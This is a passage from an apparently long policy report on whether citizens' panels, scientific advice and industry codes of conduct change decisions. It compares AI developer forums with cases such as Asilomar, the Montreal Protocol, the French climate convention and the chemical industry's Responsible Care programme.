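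The panel presented its recommendations at a public event that week, but no government or developer appears to have formally replied. Its later influence was mostly on other discussions. Two members spoke at a digital ethics summit held by the trade association techUK, according to Connected by Data (2024). The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* reports that the panel also contributed to a review of evidence that a researcher presented in Parliament. These are signs of interest in the panel's work, but developers could ignore all of them.

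Belgium's foreign ministry ran a citizens' panel that brought 60 randomly selected Belgians to Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU. They produced nine key messages, on subjects such as work, deepfakes and the environment, and presented them to policymakers, companies and the King Baudouin Foundation, according to Press Club Brussels. The ministry said the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government.

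The timing limited what the panel could change. The EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the organisers aimed instead to influence the EU's broad priorities for 2024 to 2029. Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the panel mainly built support for existing policy. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating an illusion of public involvement without seriously considering what people say.

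Some of what they saw supports the charge. Participants received no initial briefing on AI. When the early sessions were more critical of AI than the organisers had expected, they changed the mix of experts for the last session. They also told the panel to write broad "visions" rather than specific recommendations, which left little for a ministry to accept or reject.

However, the citizens' concerns about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment went beyond what the AI Act covered, as the organisers acknowledged when they presented the report. The government may have used the panel for show, but the participants still disagreed with the law in public. An official promised to pass on their work, but no change to the Act or to any company's practice appears to have followed.

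The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped Anthropic with its public constitution in 2023, runs an international series called Global Dialogues. Of the three, it has the best route to the companies because it works with them. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced both a round of dialogues about AI agents and the project's partnership in the industry-wide forum. The forum's companies were therefore an obvious audience for the results, but none appears to have said publicly what it changed because of the dialogues.

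### Public relations or slow influence

Companies have used the forums for publicity. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the 2025 results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", a clear example of symbolic use. In June 2026, a trade show included a session on the results of Meta's wearables forum, which was billed in its title as an explanation of what consumers want (AWE, *Accelerating Adoption for AI Wearables*, 2026).

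Meta also has a lot of influence over which questions the public answers. Its AI and governance teams set the topics for the 2023 forum with Stanford. Participants could say how human-like a chatbot should be, for example, but the proposals did not include whether Meta should publish the weights of its most capable models. Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that organisers of public-sector panels also limit the discussion before participants are chosen.

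Publicity can't have been Meta's only aim in running the polls. Stanford published the results in full, including those that make Meta's later decisions look bad. Meta would have faced less criticism if it had commissioned an ordinary market survey and kept the results private. It has also supported independent researchers who want to study the data.

Meta says in its defence that the 2023 forum dealt with basic values, so its staff can return to the results for many future decisions. This is plausible, because a designer who knows that people accept a chatbot's memory if they can see and delete what it stores may build those controls without mentioning the forum. Such conceptual influence can take years, but companies release AI products much faster than governments pass laws. In the three years since the forum, Meta has had many chances to name a product that it delayed, changed or cancelled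 because of what participants said, but it has named few changes and no delays or cancellations.

The forums have probably influenced some design choices, mostly where participants' wishes did not conflict with Meta's business. Neither the forums nor OpenAI's 2025 study included a promise to act on the result, which would make for a stronger test. Microsoft, for example, could ask participants whether its agents should be able to spend a customer's money without approval, and promise to keep the approval step if most wanted it. If most did, and Microsoft kept the step while a rival removed it, the public would have changed what the company did.

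## What scientific panels, citizens' assemblies and industry codes achieved in other fields

Governments asked scientists and citizens for advice, and companies wrote their own codes of conduct, long before frontier AI became a concern. Researchers have studied the results for decades, sometimes with much better data than exist on AI developers. Much of this research describes single cases, and most of the work on advice concerns governments rather than companies, but some studies compare hundreds of proposals or thousands of factories.

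### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* that advice needs three qualities before anyone will act on it. It must be *credible*, meaning its recipients believe the science is sound; *salient*, meaning it is relevant to a decision they face and arrives in time; and *legitimate*, meaning they think the process was fair and took their concerns into account. Strength in one can't make up for too little of another. In the 1990s, for example, scientists produced a Global Biodiversity Assessment that the parties to the biodiversity treaty largely ignored, because it answered questions they weren't asking.

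Improving one quality can damage another. When officials help choose a panel's questions, its report becomes more relevant but may also look political. The same problem arises when an AI company helps draft a safety code.

Some of the evidence comes from the American Great Plains, where farmers were pumping water out of an aquifer faster than rain could replace it. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and the county's agricultural adviser brought together farmers, state officials and scientists to build computer models of the aquifer. The farmers could ask what would happen if they switched from corn to wheat, and the scientists still had their work peer reviewed. Several districts in Texas, which had no such links, were ready to limit pumping by the late 1990s but had no models to persuade farmers that limits would work.

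The comparison supports the theory, but Texas law also gives landowners unusually strong rights to the water under their land. The comparison also covers only whether people got models they could use, not how much water they saved. The best-known version of the theory, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), is based on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*.

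The theory would be wrong if decision makers often ignored advice that they considered credible, relevant and fair. This is hard to test because all three qualities are matters of perception, so when someone ignores a report, it is easy to conclude afterwards that they found it lacking in one of them. A fair test would require asking them what they thought of the report before they decided whether to follow it. AI developers may well be a counterexample, since an executive can accept everything an expert says about outside audits and still refuse one because it would expose the company's secrets.

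### Organisations that answer to both sides

Another theory is that *boundary organisations*, which bring scientists and policymakers together and are accountable to both, are better at turning research into something policymakers can use. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) describe this theory in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*.

The Health Effects Institute grew out of a dispute in the late 1970s between American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency over the health effects of exhaust fumes. Each side doubted the other's science, so they agreed to fund an independent institute, with each side paying about $3 million a year. One committee chooses and oversees the research. A separate committee reviews the results and publishes its criticisms alongside them.

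In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences found that the institute's research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the research was credible but not salient enough. The institute responded by broadening its research and its board. Both sides had kept paying for the institute, which suggests that they valued it. But an organisation can also keep two funders happy by avoiding the questions that divide them most.

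Guston and colleagues present their theory as a hypothesis and had not formally tested it. The theory would be wrong if organisations that answer to only one side had just as much influence. AISI, for example, answers to the British government and not to the developers, yet OpenAI fixed the flaws AISI found in GPT-5. An organisation that answers to both sides can still be abolished. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, had a board drawn from both parties, but a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995 to save money.

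### Experts who share beliefs

In his *Introduction* to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an *epistemic community* as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence, and a policy goal. He expected governments to turn to such networks when they faced an unfamiliar problem, especially after a crisis. He thought the experts would have most influence where officials had no settled views and where members of the network took jobs inside the government.

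OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 fits this account fairly well, because researchers who had worked together on the misuse of AI had since joined the company. The Senate's AI forums were less promising by the same standard, since they included people who disagreed about whether advanced AI was dangerous at all.

Haas also proposed testing the theory by comparing governments where a network was active with governments where it was not, before and after it became active. If both groups made the same decisions, the experts probably made little difference. But *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most studies still examined single cases. Haas accepted that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, which is the symbolic use that Weiss and others described. He also thought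 the balance of power between countries limited what experts could achieve.

### Asilomar, 1975

The most famous case of scientists regulating themselves concerns recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause some recombinant DNA experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume.

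They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. A riskier experiment would need a more secure laboratory and a microbe too weak to survive outside it, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines along these lines. A university scientist who broke them could lose federal money.

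The Asilomar meeting probably determined much of the content of the NIH guidelines, but NIH would very likely have issued some rules without it. Berg's group had asked the agency in 1974 to set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, and the agency did so before the meeting.

The guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own research, although many said they would comply. This is the main reason Asilomar is a poor model for frontier AI. NIH could enforce the scientists' agreement because the scientists depended on its grants, whereas the leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers.

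A less famous panel had more effect on private laboratories. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a group of residents, most of them not scientists, whether to allow them. After months of hearings, the group recommended letting the work go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. In 1977, the council made these recommendations law for companies as well as universities. Scientists had already worked out how to contain microbes, so the residents only had to decide whether the precautions were good enough for their city. Larch, the invented developer, could put a similar question to a representative group.

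### The Montreal Protocol's technical panels

The experts who advised governments on protecting the ozone layer included many people from industry, and their advice helped make the rules stricter. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, by about half before the end of the century. They also agreed to have expert panels review the controls at least every four years.

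Atmospheric scientists assessed the damage to the ozone layer. Other panels, which included engineers from companies that made or used CFCs, assessed the alternatives. Electronics companies, for example, used a CFC to clean circuit boards. Their engineers reported that manufacturers could clean the boards with water or solder them in a way that made cleaning unnecessary. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

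Edward Parson, in his history of the ozone negotiations, gives the technical panels much of the credit for the tighter timetable for cutting CFCs. Governments that wanted faster cuts had to know whether factories could manage them, and the panels' engineers could answer that better than diplomats. Other causes contributed too. Evidence of damage to the ozone layer had become much stronger, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It also hoped to sell the replacements.

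International panels also helped with trust. According to Guston and colleagues, research on the ozone talks suggested that negotiators assumed any single country's science was tainted by its political interests. Engineers from competing companies could also challenge one another's claims about what was impossible.

By contrast, companies often asked for looser requirements in the European code of practice for AI. One difference is that the ozone engineers were advising on how to meet a target that governments had already set, so they could help their employers most by finding a substitute early. The developers who met the code's drafters were discussing what the requirements should be, and getting one removed was the most useful thing they could do for their employers.

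### How governments treat citizens' proposals

The influence of citizens' assemblies is harder to judge, because a government may adopt a recommendation it already supported. Jacquet and van der Does (2021), who reviewed research on such panels, therefore distinguish between whether a decision matches a panel's recommendation, whether officials considered the recommendation, and whether the way the government makes policy changed lastingly. Most arguments about whether an assembly succeeded are only about whether the decision matched the recommendation.

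*Cherry-picking participation* (Font and colleagues, 2018) is one of the few large comparisons. It followed more than 500 proposals from public consultations run by Spanish local authorities, including participatory budgets as well as discussions. The authorities were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support among their own staff. They were also more likely to carry out proposals from better-designed consultations.

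OpenAI's response to its 2025 study fits this pattern. The Spanish results also suggest that the share of proposals adopted exaggerates the public's influence, because cheap and uncontroversial proposals are the ones a council is most likely to have carried out anyway.

The French climate convention shows how much such a count can depend on who makes it. In 2019, after the yellow vest protests against a fuel tax, President Macron's government convened 150 people chosen by lot and asked them how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. In June 2020 they made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to send them "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulation, but he immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways.

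The government then weakened many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. The government could count this proposal as partly carried out, and on that basis it claimed to have acted on a large majority. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only about a tenth as adopted unchanged. In early 2021, the members gave the government's response a grade of about three out of ten.

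Neither count measures what the convention changed. Without the convention, France might have passed no limit on short flights, in which case even the weaker limit was an achievement. But Macron's promise let people see how far the government had departed from the proposals. Meta made no such promise before its forums, so nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for its chatbots.

Citizens' assemblies have had their clearest successes where voters made the final decision. In Ireland, recommendations from a convention and a later assembly led to referendums that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 and removed the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018. But Irish governments chose which recommendations to put to voters and did not act on many others. The rules of the vote also matter. In 2005, nearly 58% of voters in British Columbia supported an electoral system designed by an assembly, but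 the proposal failed because the government had required 60%.

### Responsible Care

Researchers studying industry codes can do more than count proposals. American factories must report their releases of many toxic chemicals, so researchers can check whether companies that adopted a code polluted less.

The best-studied code is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association launched the programme in 1989 and required every member to take part.

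The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose how much to cut and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year. By 2000, the association had not expelled any member for falling short. AI safety frameworks leave developers similar freedom.

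King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that releasing one pound of arsenic counted as much as releasing 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent. They then estimated how much a plant would be expected to pollute given its size and line of business, and measured how far above or below that figure each plant was.

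The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the code's members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. After 1990, the rest of the industry began improving faster while members continued at about their earlier pace. Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members.

King and Lenox were cautious about whether the programme had made members worse. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for permanent differences between companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this analysis depended on the few plants whose membership had changed, and that the data on production were poor. They therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Pressure on a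 company over its factory in New Jersey, for example, might lead it to join but would not directly change how much its factory in Louisiana polluted. They too found no sign that membership reduced pollution, and some of their estimates suggested that membership increased it.

The results on accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely. The code may have helped companies do something they already wanted to do, since an explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

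### What outside certification added

When *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported the findings on pollution, the industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced outside verification for security. From 2005, every member had to have an independent body certify that it complied with the programme.

Researchers have found little benefit from third-party certification of a code that companies had policed themselves. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. A large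 improvement should have been visible in these studies, but a small one could have been lost in such variable data.

A likely reason is that the certifiers checked how companies managed their pollution, not whether the pollution stayed within a limit. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire could have the same problem, because they will assess controls that each company designs for itself.

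The programme did help the industry in another way. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. A code can therefore benefit companies even if it does not reduce pollution. According to *Industry Codes of Practice*, trade associations' past codes served mainly to improve public opinion and forestall regulation.

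The nuclear industry had a better record. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that a code may need "informed outsiders" who can find out what a company is doing and punish it.

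The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI has few developers too, but they compete intensely.

### Conditions linked to uptake

| Condition | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People find the advice credible, relevant and fair | Environmental research and advice | Mostly case studies |
| Someone with power over the outcome has a reason to use the advice | Asilomar and NIH; Irish referendums | Case studies |
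| Industry experts advise on how to meet a target that others set | Montreal Protocol | One case study |
| The proposal is cheap, fits existing policy and has support inside the organisation | Spanish local authorities | Comparison of more than 500 proposals |
| The measure also protects the company itself | Responsible Care: fewer accidents, but no less pollution | Comparisons of plants; the explanation is an inference |
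| Informed outsiders can punish a company that falls short | Nuclear inspections; Responsible Care's weak results without penalties | A case study for the benefit of penalties; comparisons of plants for the weakness of codes without them |
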